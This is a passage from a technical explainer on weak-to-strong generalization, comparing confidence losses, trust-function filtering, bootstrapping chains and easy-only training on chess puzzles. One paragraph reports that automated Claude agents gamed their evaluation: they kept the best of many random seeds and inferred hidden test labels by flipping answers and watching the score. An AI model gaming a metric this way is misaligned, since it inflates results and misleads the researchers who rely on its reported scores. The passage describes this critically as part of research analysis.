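Burns and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps every label but lets the student overrule some of them. On a yes/no question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The auxiliary confidence loss is

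$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The first term pulls the student towards the weak label. The second pulls it towards its own current answer, which $\hat f_t(x)$ rounds to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

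Using both terms is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes" and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The student therefore learns to disagree more confidently. On the language tasks, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. EleutherAI later tried a version with an 8-billion-parameter student and found only weak signs of a benefit. That version beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, which could be chance.

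Rewarding a student for its own answers may reinforce its biases. A student that answers "yes" slightly too often would learn to do so even more. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers count as "yes", which matches the roughly even split in their datasets. They got bad results from simpler confidence losses when the data were very unbalanced or when they skipped this step.

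That balancing step has no natural equivalent in chess. "Yes" is a possible answer to every question in a yes/no dataset, but "Qf5" is the best move in one position and illegal in most others, so it has no correct share of the batch. Training could still reinforce whichever move the student prefers, but without balancing, a habit such as taking every available piece could keep reinforcing itself. The researchers describe the balancing as practical only when there are few possible answers.

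They also tried a loss that might suit chess better. It multiplies the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the supervisor gives the best move 20% and a losing move 21%, while the student gives them 30% and 10%. The products are 0.060 and 0.021, so the best move gets almost three times the weight of the losing one. This loss beat naive finetuning on two language tasks, though by less than the main confidence loss, and the paper reports no chess results for it. Using it on chess would also require the supervisor's full probabilities, which the chess experiment discarded.

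### How a trust function selects labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues went back to filtering, but used the supervisor's internal activations. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates from these activations the chance that the supervisor's answer is correct. They tested it with two families of openly available language models, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The supervisor was the smallest model in each family, with 1 billion parameters for OLMo2 and 0.6 billion for Qwen3.

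On chess, the procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers briefly finetune the supervisor on 10,000 correctly labelled puzzles so that it can produce moves at all.
2. They have it answer a further set of labelled puzzles and mark each answer right or wrong. For each one they also save the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the end of its answer. The trust function learns to predict the mark from these activations.
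3. The supervisor labels a separate pool of puzzles, and the trust function gives each label a score from 0 to 1 without access to the stored answers.
4. The student trains on the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.

A trust function could, in principle, do no more than recognize easy puzzles. One of the paper's tests suggests that it also picks up something about the chosen move. When the network read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the supervisor had written a move, it ranked a random correct label above a random wrong one 74% of the time. At the end of the answer this rose to 96%. (Guessing would give 50%.)

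Every method in the comparison trains the student on 50,000 puzzles, so a stricter filter needs a larger pool. The paper reports 95% purity (the share of selected labels that are correct) for the Qwen3 selection, or 47,500 correct labels. If the supervisor is right on 6.9% of puzzles, as it was on the test set, finding that many requires a pool of at least about 690,000 puzzles. Lichess has enough puzzles for this, but in a field with only 50,000 problems, the filter could keep only a few thousand.

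The published figures for the Qwen3 filter are not quite consistent. Its scores have a mean squared error of 0.113, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With a supervisor that is right 6.9% of the time, giving every label a score of 0.069 would give a lower error of 0.064. The filter's scores are otherwise well calibrated, so the most likely explanation is that correct labels were much more common among the puzzles used to evaluate the filter than on the student test. High purity is easier to reach when more labels are correct, so the 95% figure may be too optimistic for the pool.

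### Results on Lichess puzzles

The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. The confidence filter keeps the labels to which the supervisor gave the highest probability. The paper reports Recovery instead of PGR, so the PGR columns are calculated here from its accuracies.

| Student | Naive | Confidence filter | Trust function | Correct labels | PGR, naive | PGR, trust function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
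| **OLMo2, supervisor 28.5%** | | | | | | |
| 1B | 34.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 7B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| **Qwen3, supervisor 6.9%** | | | | | | |
| 0.6B | 10.6 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| 4B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 8B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
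| 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The trust function beat naive finetuning for all eight students. In the Qwen3 family, it roughly matched or beat training on correct labels, and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 4.2 points higher than the same model trained on correct answers. The larger OLMo2 students scored 12 to 13 points lower than the same models trained on correct answers.

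Recovery hides much of this difference between the families because it is measured from zero, so a student scores above zero just by matching its supervisor. The naively finetuned OLMo2 13B student has a Recovery of 70% but a PGR of only 0.38. The two measures nearly agree for the Qwen3 14B student because its supervisor scores only 6.9%, which is close to zero.

The plain confidence filter also did better than the 2023 results might suggest. In the OLMo2 family it gave about 70% to 90% of the trust function's gain over naive finetuning, and with the Qwen3 4B student it did better than the trust function. This is broadly consistent with the finding that confidence helps when labels are very bad, since both supervisors were wrong on most puzzles. Filtering by the confidence the supervisor stated in words was less reliable, and for four of the five Qwen3 students it was worse than no filter.

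### Why the two families differ

The naive OLMo2 results look much like OpenAI's from 2023. Moving from the 1B student to the 13B one raises accuracy by only 3.6 points when the students are trained on weak labels, but by 16.8 points when they are trained on correct labels, and PGR falls. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy after training on weak labels rises with each increase in student size, and PGR is highest for the largest student. A smaller size gap can't explain this difference, because the largest Qwen3 student is about 23 times as big as its supervisor, while the largest OLMo2 student is only 13 times as big.

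Qwen3's high PGR is probably due in part to a ceiling that is too low. The students and the ceiling models each trained on 50,000 puzzles once, in batches of 128, for about 390 weight updates, compared with about 7,800 for OpenAI's chess models. Qwen3 14B scored 39.9% after training on correct labels but 44.1% after training on filtered weak labels, so 39.9% can't be its limit. Using 44.1% as the ceiling would lower its naive PGR from 0.95 to 0.84, and using the 54.5% that the similarly sized OLMo2 model reached would lower it to 0.66.

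Training the models on more correctly labeled puzzles might not have fixed this. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues increased the number of correct labels from 25,000 to 50,000 for two of the smaller Qwen3 models, the 1.7B model fell from 23.8% to 23.0% and the 4B model from 38.7% to 36.3%. Several passes through the data or a different learning rate might help more.

Learning the answer format probably matters too, and even wrong labels can teach it. Without any finetuning, the models often failed to write a valid move, which is why they all scored 0.0%. The prompts list every piece with its square, along with whose turn it is, castling rights and move counters, instead of using the move lists that OpenAI's models knew from pretraining.

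Results from the same experiment with different numbers of correct labels fit this explanation. The Qwen3 4B model scored 1.6% with 1,000 correct labels, 4.0% with 5,000 and 28.4% with 10,000. The next 15,000 labels added about 10 points, and the 25,000 after that added nothing. The jump between 5,000 and 10,000 labels looks more like learning the format than learning tactics. Naive finetuning on 50,000 mostly wrong labels took the same model to 27.0%, and much of that could be chess ability it already had but couldn't use in the test's format. That would still be elicitation, but an unusually easy kind, because the format was part of what held the model back.

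The supervisors were also undertrained compared with their students. The smallest student in each family is the same pretrained model as its supervisor, and it still improved by training on that supervisor's labels, from 28.5% to 34.7% in OLMo2, so a difference in ability can't be the cause. The 7B student gained 8.5 points over the supervisor and the 13B student gained 9.8, so a student no stronger than the supervisor achieved roughly two thirds of their gains. In the Qwen3 family, the same-size student gained 3.7 points and the largest gained 31.2.

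None of this explains why OLMo2 had worse transfer despite its much better supervisor. A supervisor that plays some chess may make more consistent mistakes, which a student can learn, while the errors of a supervisor with 6.9% accuracy may be closer to noise. Agreement rates between these students and their supervisors would help test this, but the paper doesn't include them.

The filtered OLMo2 results suggest that copied mistakes are only a small part of the problem. The trust function selected labels that were 93% correct, which makes this run close to the control that only removes wrong labels. Training on the selected labels closed only 4.2 points of the 15.9-point gap between naive finetuning and training on correct labels for the 7B student, and 3.2 of 16.2 points for the 13B student. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to missing information, since a filter can't supply answers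 to puzzles that the supervisor never solves. Training the OLMo2 students on the same selected puzzles with the stored answers would help confirm this, but the researchers ran that control only for Qwen3.

### How filtered labels can beat correct ones

A student might do better when trained on filtered weak labels than on correct ones partly because the two training sets contain different puzzles. The set with correct labels is a random sample, whereas the trust function selects puzzles with lower ratings on average. The filter might therefore help by giving the student easier puzzles to start with, apart from any effect on label quality.

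Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with the two controls mentioned earlier, one using random puzzles of matched difficulty and the other using the filtered puzzles with their stored answers. The table shows the Qwen3 students' accuracy in per cent.

| Training set | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels (naive) | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Puzzles matched for difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
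| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles account for most of the filter's gain over naive finetuning at 1.7 billion parameters and about a third of it at 4 billion. They slightly hurt the two larger students, so difficulty alone can't explain why the 14B student did so well.

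The choice of puzzles still seems to matter a lot for that student. It scored 43.6% when trained on the filtered puzzles with correct labels, and 39.9% when trained on random puzzles with correct labels. That difference accounts for 3.7 points of its 4.2-point lead over ordinary training on correct answers. The filtered puzzles must differ from random ones in some way that ratings don't capture. A tiny model can solve them, so they may repeat a few simple patterns. The researchers also found that filtered examples push the student's weights in more similar directions than other examples do. That is consistent with repeated patterns, but it doesn't show that the similarity causes the gain.

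For the 4B and 8B students, the filtered puzzles were slightly worse than random ones when both had correct labels. The 8B student did better only with the supervisor's own moves, scoring 38.0% against 36.2% with the stored answers. This is surprising because the two sets of labels differed on only 4.73% of the puzzles, or about 2,400.

The paper's explanation is that many of the moves marked wrong are actually good. When Stockfish compared the supervisor's move with the stored one in these disputed cases, it often rated the supervisor's move higher. The paper also reports that 66.1% of the moves the filter kept led to a winning mate.

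Many of these cases are probably mate-in-one puzzles with more than one solution, where a tiny model could easily find a mate other than the stored one. It is less likely that the supervisor often found a better move, because Lichess searched these positions deeply and strong engines agree with nearly all its answers. A difference in the engine's score can also be meaningless when both moves win easily. Even if the alternative moves are just as good, it isn't clear why training on them should improve a student's score on a test that accepts only the stored move.

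The small differences may be noise between training runs. The paper's significance tests show whether two trained models differ on the test puzzles, but they don't show whether repeating the training would give the same result. The 4B model's score fell 2.4 points after its correct labels doubled, which suggests that this noise could be larger than the filtered 8B student's 1-point lead. The 14B student's lead is more convincing, though repeated runs would be useful there too.

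### The filter needs correct labels

The main reservation is that the trust function learns from puzzles with known answers. In the experiments that varied its training data, it had up to 50,000 of them, in addition to the 10,000 for the supervisor. With the full set, the trust function can therefore use more correct labels than the ceiling model it is compared with. The student never trains on those answers, but the trust function trained on them selects the labels the student sees. The 2023 setup was stricter because correct answers trained the supervisor but were not used to select its labels.

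Far fewer answers might be enough. A trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles ranked a correct label above a wrong one 84% of the time, and one trained on 100 puzzles did so 76% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report how well students do when trained on labels selected by these two functions, which would be useful to know.

For problems that people can't solve, nobody would have even 100 correct answers. The natural workaround is to train the filter on easier problems that people can check, then use it on harder ones. The chess experiment didn't test this, since the filter's training puzzles and the pool came from the same distribution. The paper's mathematics experiment came closer, using a filter trained on a standard set of problems to select answers to a harder set. About 69% of the selected answers were correct, compared with 95% in chess, but the students still achieved about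 90% of the improvement that correct labels gave. A filter trained on chess did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, ranking correct answers above wrong ones 56% of the time.

Filters that use no correct labels have worked less well. EleutherAI trained simple classifiers to predict the weak labels from the student's activations, then dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. The resulting students did worse than naively finetuned ones.

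There is also a theoretical reason to expect problems with filtering. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies a student choosing among several weak supervisors. It constructs two situations where the supervisors give exactly the same answers but the student should favour a different supervisor in each. No amount of unlabelled data can tell the two situations apart, but a limited number of correct labels can. The proof covers linear students that predict numbers, so it doesn't strictly apply to language models choosing chess moves, but it makes it seem unlikely that a filter could work in general without some outside check on what is correct.

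### Anthropic's automated search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports an even higher PGR outside chess. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The models had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

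Correct answers also influenced this search. The agents never received the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score went up. The PGR of 0.97 may therefore partly reflect fitting to that test.

Trials on new data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's production training system produced no significant improvement.

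All three tasks have only two possible answers, and most of the five methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail depend on this:

- **Swapping the replies (PGR 0.93).** The student should give opposite answers when the two replies change places, so the method rewards consistency under the swap. A chess position has no such pair to swap.
- **Modelling the supervisor's errors (0.78).** The method estimates how often the supervisor mistakes A for B and B for A. In chess, the possible confusions involve about 30 moves and change with every position.
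- **Comparing similar examples (0.75).** It favours labels that match those of similar examples. This needs a small set of shared answers, whereas two similar chess positions can easily have different best moves.
- **Measuring what the student can learn (0.62).** It checks how much the student's error on each example falls during training. That would work for chess moves, but the method then shifts doubtful labels towards a probability of one half, which would need a replacement.

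The remaining method, with a PGR of 0.68, could be used on chess puzzles almost unchanged. The student first trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Unlike the 2023 confidence filter, this method eventually includes the harder puzzles, but the student also ends up training on the wrong labels.

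## Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size

Bootstrapping changes the supervisor, whereas filtering improves the training set by discarding some of the supervisor's labels. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises an even larger one, until the chain reaches the strong student. Alignment researchers had discussed this idea for years before the 2023 experiment. In their version, people would train a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use that model to train the next one.

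On chess, Burns and colleagues used chains of four models.

1. The researchers finetune model 1, the smallest, on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers.
2. Model 1 labels 50,000 new puzzles, and model 2 trains on those labels.
3. Model 2 labels another 50,000 new puzzles, and model 3 trains on those.
4. Model 3 labels a last set of 50,000 new puzzles for model 4, the strong student.

Only model 1 trains on correct answers, so the chain needs no more correct answers than training model 4 directly on model 1's labels. Each step uses new puzzles so that no model labels puzzles it has trained on.

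The chains raised PGR compared with direct training, especially for the larger students. Accuracy had flattened under direct training as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but it kept rising with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping was also the best method the researchers found for chess with GPT-4 as the student and a first supervisor roughly at GPT-2's level. As with the direct runs, the paper shows the scores only as curves.

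It is less clear whether bootstrapping kept students from ending up worse than before training. Burns and colleagues compared both direct and bootstrapped students with the zero-shot baseline. They write that some students with much weaker supervisors fell below it, but they don't say whether any of those students were bootstrapped.

### Why smaller steps can help

Direct transfer on chess worked far better when the gap between supervisor and student was small, where PGR could exceed 0.4, than when it was large. Bootstrapping replaces one large gap with several small ones by using a chain of intermediate-size models, each supervising the next.

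Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four models have ceilings of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Model 1 is trained on correct answers, so it scores 30%. A direct jump from model 1 to model 4 with a PGR of 0.1 closes 3 of the 30 points between them and gives 33%. Suppose instead that each small step has a PGR of 0.5. Model 2 gets halfway from 30% to its ceiling of 40%, which is 35%. Model 3 gets halfway from 35% to 50%, which is 42.5%, and model 4 gets halfway from 42.5% to 60%, which is 51.25%. Measured from model 1 to model 4, the chain has a PGR of about 0.71, higher than that of any single step, because each student also closes part of the gap between its supervisor's score and its supervisor's ceiling.

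The table shows how the result changes with the PGR of the steps.

| Route | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jump, PGR 0.1 | – | – | 33.0% |
| Three steps, PGR 0.5 each | 35.0% | 42.5% | 51.3% |
| Three steps, PGR 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1 | 35.0% | 39.5% | 41.6% |
| Three steps, PGR 0.1 each | 31.0% | 32.9% | 35.6% |

The last row shows that this arithmetic favours chains. Three small steps would beat the direct jump even if small steps were no better than large ones. A PGR of about 0.05 per step would be enough to match the direct jump.

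If PGR really were constant, the intermediate sizes would be unnecessary. Model 4 could jump directly to 33% and then label puzzles for a fresh copy of itself. The two copies are the same size, so we can assume a PGR of 0.5 again. The first copy would reach 46.5% and the second 53.25%, which is better than the chain. With enough copies, the score would approach 60% without anyone supplying another correct answer, which seems very implausible.

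One reason to doubt a constant PGR is that each model can pass its errors on to the next. Suppose model 1 never finds quiet moves, the ones that neither capture nor give check. The labels used to train model 2 then contain almost no quiet moves, so model 2 may learn to avoid them, even if it would have found some before training. Its labels for model 3 would then have the same bias.

Intermediate supervisors also score below their own ceilings, unlike the supervisors used to measure the PGR above 0.4, which had trained on correct answers. In the example, model 3 scores 42.5%, but a model of its size trained on correct answers would score 50%. Model 3 therefore makes some mistakes that a well-trained model of its size wouldn't, and model 4 may not correct them as easily.

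### The extra puzzles and training

A chain also uses more puzzles and more training than a direct jump. In the 2023 setup, a chain uses 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles and three training runs on weak labels, with about 23,400 weight updates in total, while a direct jump uses 50,000 puzzles and 7,800 updates. The strong student trains for the same time on the same number of puzzles either way, so any benefit from the extra resources has to reach it through better labels. It isn't clear that training models of intermediate size is the best use of those resources.

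The most important control is a direct jump with the same total number of labels, in which model 1 labels all 150,000 puzzles for model 4. But more weak labels can make a student copy its supervisor more closely, so it would be fairest to compare the chain with the better of two direct runs, one with 50,000 labels and one with 150,000.

A second control would keep the three rounds but remove the intermediate sizes. Model 4 would train on model 1's labels, then label new puzzles for a fresh copy of itself, which would do the same for another copy. If this worked as well as the chain, the benefit would come from repeated relabelling. This is plausible, because the smallest OLMo2 student in the 2026 experiments scored 34.7% after training on labels from a supervisor of the same size that scored 28.5%. Burns and colleagues report neither control, so their result shows that the whole procedure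 helps on chess but not which part is responsible.

### The 2026 chains

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran chains from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion one, both with and without a trust function, the small network that picks out weak labels likely to be correct. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, direct from 0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
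| Naive, chained | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, direct from 0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, direct from 8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered, chained | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The best 14B student scores 10.1 points more than the naive direct one. Filtering alone gives most of that improvement, 6.0 points, and chaining alone gives 1.0. The remaining 3.1 points appear only when the two are combined, so chaining adds about four times as much with a filter as without one.

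The one-point gain from naive chaining could easily be noise, since the 4B model's score moved by more than two points when the researchers just changed its number of correct labels. The gain is also surprisingly small given how much the labels improved. The supervisor in the direct run solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, while the chained 8B model that supervised the 14B model solved 34.2%. If those rates hold for the training puzzles, the 14B model had about 17,100 correct labels instead of 3,450.

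This result probably reflects the Qwen3 setup more than chains in general. The naive direct student already reached 38.1%, and correct labels brought the same model only to 40.0%, so there was little left to gain without a filter. PGR in this family also didn't fall as students got larger, which removes the main reason for taking small steps. The OLMo2 family would have been a better test because its naive students fell much further short of their ceilings, but the paper has no OLMo2 chain.

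Cleaner labels can't account for much of the larger, 4.1-point gain from filtered chaining, because labels selected from the 0.6B model were already about 95% correct. But a better supervisor gives the filter more to choose from. A supervisor with 40.1% accuracy can supply 47,500 correct labels from about 118,000 puzzles, while the 0.6B model needs at least 690,000. The better supervisor also solves kinds of puzzle that the 0.6B model never does, so the student may have trained on a wider range of tactics. Training another 14B model on the same puzzles with their stored answers would help test this.

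About half of the 4.1 points may not come from chaining itself. A single filtered step from an 8B supervisor, with no chain before it, gave 46.1%. The full chain scored 2.1 points higher, which is again close to the size of the noise.

The filtered chain also loses one of bootstrapping's main advantages, because it uses correct answers at every step, whereas the 2023 chains used them only to train the first model. Each new supervisor needs its own trust function, since the function takes that supervisor's activations as input. The researchers chose chess partly because Lichess has enough puzzles to train all of these functions. The 48.2% student beat the one trained on correct labels by 8.2 points, but producing it may well have required more correct answers.

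### Where chains gained little or nothing

In preliminary experiments outside chess, Burns and colleagues found that bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on the preference data behind ChatGPT. They explain that small steps help only if PGR is higher for small gaps than for large ones, as it was on chess. On the other tasks, PGR stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap grew, so splitting a large gap into smaller steps had no obvious advantage.

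The preference data, where naive PGR was usually about 0.1, also give a rough check on the arithmetic above. If every step in a chain recovered a tenth of its gap, the invented example would give 35.6% instead of 33%, and the chain's overall PGR would rise from 0.1 to 0.19. The real chains brought no improvement. This is probably because later steps have a lower PGR than the first, though an experiment could also miss a gain this small.

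*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that chains did slightly worse than direct transfer on mathematics problems. Unlike in the chess method, the student writes its own solutions, and the supervisor rates each word or part of a word by how likely the supervisor itself would have been to write it. The first supervisor, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, scored 39.8%.

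| Student | Direct from 0.5B | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Each difference is small, and each setting has only one run. But all the chains did worse than the direct jump, as did three more that used a different training objective, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer chains also ended slightly lower than shorter ones.

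These results fit the explanation from 2023. With the same models trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, PGR for the direct jump is about 0.64 for the 3B student and 0.8 for the 14B student. PGR rises with the gap, as on the language tasks, partly because the larger students were already much better than their supervisor before training. A chain shouldn't help much here, by the reasoning of Burns and colleagues.

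But that doesn't explain why the chains did worse. The 1.5B model in the middle of the chain scored 53.0%, well above the 0.5B model's 39.8%, yet the 3B student learned slightly less from it than from the 0.5B model. Bao and colleagues suggest that each step may pass on only some of what the first supervisor learned from reinforcement learning.

Another of their experiments supports the worry about supervisors that fall short of their own ceilings. They stopped training a 3B supervisor early, when it scored 66.0%, although it would have reached 73.6%. A 7B student reached 73.8% under this supervisor. The same student did better, reaching 77.5%, under a fully trained 1.5B supervisor that scored only 63.6%. Every intermediate model in a bootstrapped chain also falls short of its ceiling, though because of its labels rather than because its training stopped early.

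Two papers from 2024 tried a single intermediate model. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, students based on Mistral-7B generalized better when a weak model supervised them through an intermediate one than when it supervised them directly. Results were less encouraging in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, where a weak model supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then supervised GPT-4o mini. The extra step protected some of GPT-4o mini's accuracy from the bad labels, but the paper concludes that too much corruption still reached it. This resembles the damage in the direct chess runs and suggests that an intermediate model can reduce such damage without removing it.

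The best number of steps probably depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies this question for a related procedure, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. It gives conditions under which the procedure works and an optimal number of levels. But it models oversight as a game between the two models, so its optimum doesn't apply to training on weak labels.

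### What theory says about long chains

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a theorem about a single step, for students that predict numbers. The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. The proof assumes that the student finds the best fit to the labels, that the functions it can learn form a convex set (any blend of two of them is also in the set), and that the correct function is among them.

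If these assumptions hold at every step, the guaranteed gains add up along a chain. But a student that can reproduce its supervisor perfectly has zero misfit and will gain nothing. This is a particular risk in bootstrapping because each student is larger than its supervisor and can usually represent more functions. A chain could therefore improve at its first step and then stall.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that applies to chains of any length. Their models are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the second. A weak model has few random features (first-layer units) and a strong one has many. A student can beat its supervisor if its training stops early, because it learns the main pattern in the labels before it learns many of the supervisor's errors.

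The proof treats functions as vectors. The length of a function $f$, written $\|f\|$, is the square root of its average squared output. Let $f^*$ be the correct function, scaled so that $\|f^*\| = 1$, and define the error of $f$ as $\|f - f^*\|^2$. A model that always answers zero therefore has an error of 1. The proof has three steps.

1. The first supervisor, $f_1$, trains on correct answers and finds the closest function to $f^*$ that its features allow. The line from $f_1$ to $f^*$ is then at a right angle to $f_1$, just as the shortest line from a point to a floor is at a right angle to the floor. If the supervisor's error is $L$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|f_1\|^2 = 1 - L$.
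2. Each student starts from zero and moves towards its supervisor's answers. Its predictions can be split into independent components, each of which grows from zero towards the supervisor's value without passing it. The student is therefore never longer than its supervisor, and the same holds for the next student, and so on down the chain.
3. The last student, $f_n$, thus has a length of at most $\sqrt{1-L}$. The correct function has length 1, so the distance between them is at least the difference between the two lengths.

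Squaring that distance gives

$$\text{error of } f_n \;\ge\; \left(1-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{L^2}{4}$$

For example, a supervisor with an error of 0.36 has a length of 0.8. No chain that starts from it can get the error below (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, however many models it includes and however large they are. Reaching that limit would still be a ninefold improvement.

The proof for chains works because length never increases, whichever model supplies the labels. Applying the one-step limit repeatedly would not have established the result. It would allow an error of 0.04 after the first step and about 0.0004 after the second, so it would not rule out an error arbitrarily close to zero after a long enough chain. The one-step limit also assumes that the supervisor trained on correct answers, which is true only of the first supervisor.

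The proof doesn't cover students that start from a pretrained model. They don't start from zero, so they can be longer than their supervisor, and the second step fails. The chess students were pretrained on data that included games by good club players, which could supply moves that no earlier model in the chain would have found. Training a chain of chess networks from random weights would help show how much of the 2023 gain depended on those games.

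## Training only on easy puzzles

Filtering and bootstrapping both start with some wrong labels. Another approach is to have the supervisor label only the problems it can be trusted to get right. People could do this with an advanced AI system by labelling the problems they can check and hoping the system extends what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization and tested it on chess puzzles.

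Let $y^*(x)$ be the correct move in puzzle $x$ and $f_w(x)$ the move a weak supervisor chooses. In naive finetuning, the student trains on pairs $(x, f_w(x))$, with $x$ drawn from puzzles of every difficulty. In the easy-only version, it trains on pairs $(x, y^*(x))$, but only for puzzles rated below some cap. The inputs then differ between training and testing while the correct answer to each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift.

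The student then has no mistakes to copy, but it can still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the answer to most easy puzzles is a capture or a check. A student that always looks for a capture or a check would do well in training but miss quiet moves like the "Qf5" in the 2253-rated example.

Even a perfect filter would leave mostly easy puzzles, so the easy-only experiment also gives a rough idea of how much difficulty would remain after filtering.

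### The 2023 experiment with rating caps

Burns and colleagues made six easy training sets, capped at puzzle ratings of 800, 900, 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300. Each set had 50,000 random puzzles with correct answers, except the one capped at 800, which had 25,000 because there weren't enough puzzles that easy. For comparison, they also trained models on 50,000 puzzles of all difficulties. They tested the models on the full range of puzzles and separately on hard ones, rated 2000 or more.

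Models trained on easy puzzles generally beat the zero-shot baseline on the full range of puzzles, even with the cap at 800. On the hard puzzles, they matched the baseline or did slightly worse. PGR on those puzzles is therefore zero or slightly negative if the zero-shot score replaces the supervisor's score in the formula.

The average hides this because hard puzzles are a minority of the test. The table shows how that works, with invented numbers.

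| Puzzle rating | Share of test | Zero-shot | After easy-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1500 | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| 1500 to 1999 | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| 2000 or more | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| **All puzzles** | 100% | 40.2% | 49.5% |

The overall score rises by more than 9 points while the score on hard puzzles falls by 2. Even if the model solved no hard puzzles, its average would still rise to 48%.

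The students did improve on puzzles harder than the ones they trained on. Burns and colleagues broke down the results by difficulty for the caps of 900 and 1200, and the improvement over zero-shot often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. By the Elo formula, a person who solves half of all 900-rated puzzles should solve only about 3% of 1500-rated ones.

The reason the improvement stopped before 2000 is less clear. The students may have learned habits that suit easy puzzles, in which case they should play more captures and checks on hard puzzles after training than before. Or they may never have had the skill needed for hard puzzles, so training could not elicit it. The researchers also trained models only on hard puzzles, which helps to separate these explanations. If training on hard puzzles raises the score on hard puzzles well above zero-shot and training on easy ones doesn't, the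 model could have learned more than it did from the easy puzzles. The paper shows this comparison only as curves.

Results outside chess are more encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) finds that as few as ten easy examples can draw out a language model's relevant knowledge, and that their difficulty matters little. The widest difficulty gap it tests is between third-grade and college-level science questions. These results may be better than those in chess because a language model is more likely to already know college science than to be able to solve a 2000-rated puzzle.

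The evidence on language tasks is also mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an ongoing debate, with some studies finding that hard training data generalize better. Burns and colleagues measured an example's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently got it right. Even with every label correct and the number of examples fixed, including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models trained on easy examples often did well.

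They also had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and turned its judgements into difficulty ratings. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this measure generalized very well. But if the ratings were noisy, some hard questions would have ended up in the "easy" training set, making generalization look better than it was.

### Giving a network more steps on harder puzzles

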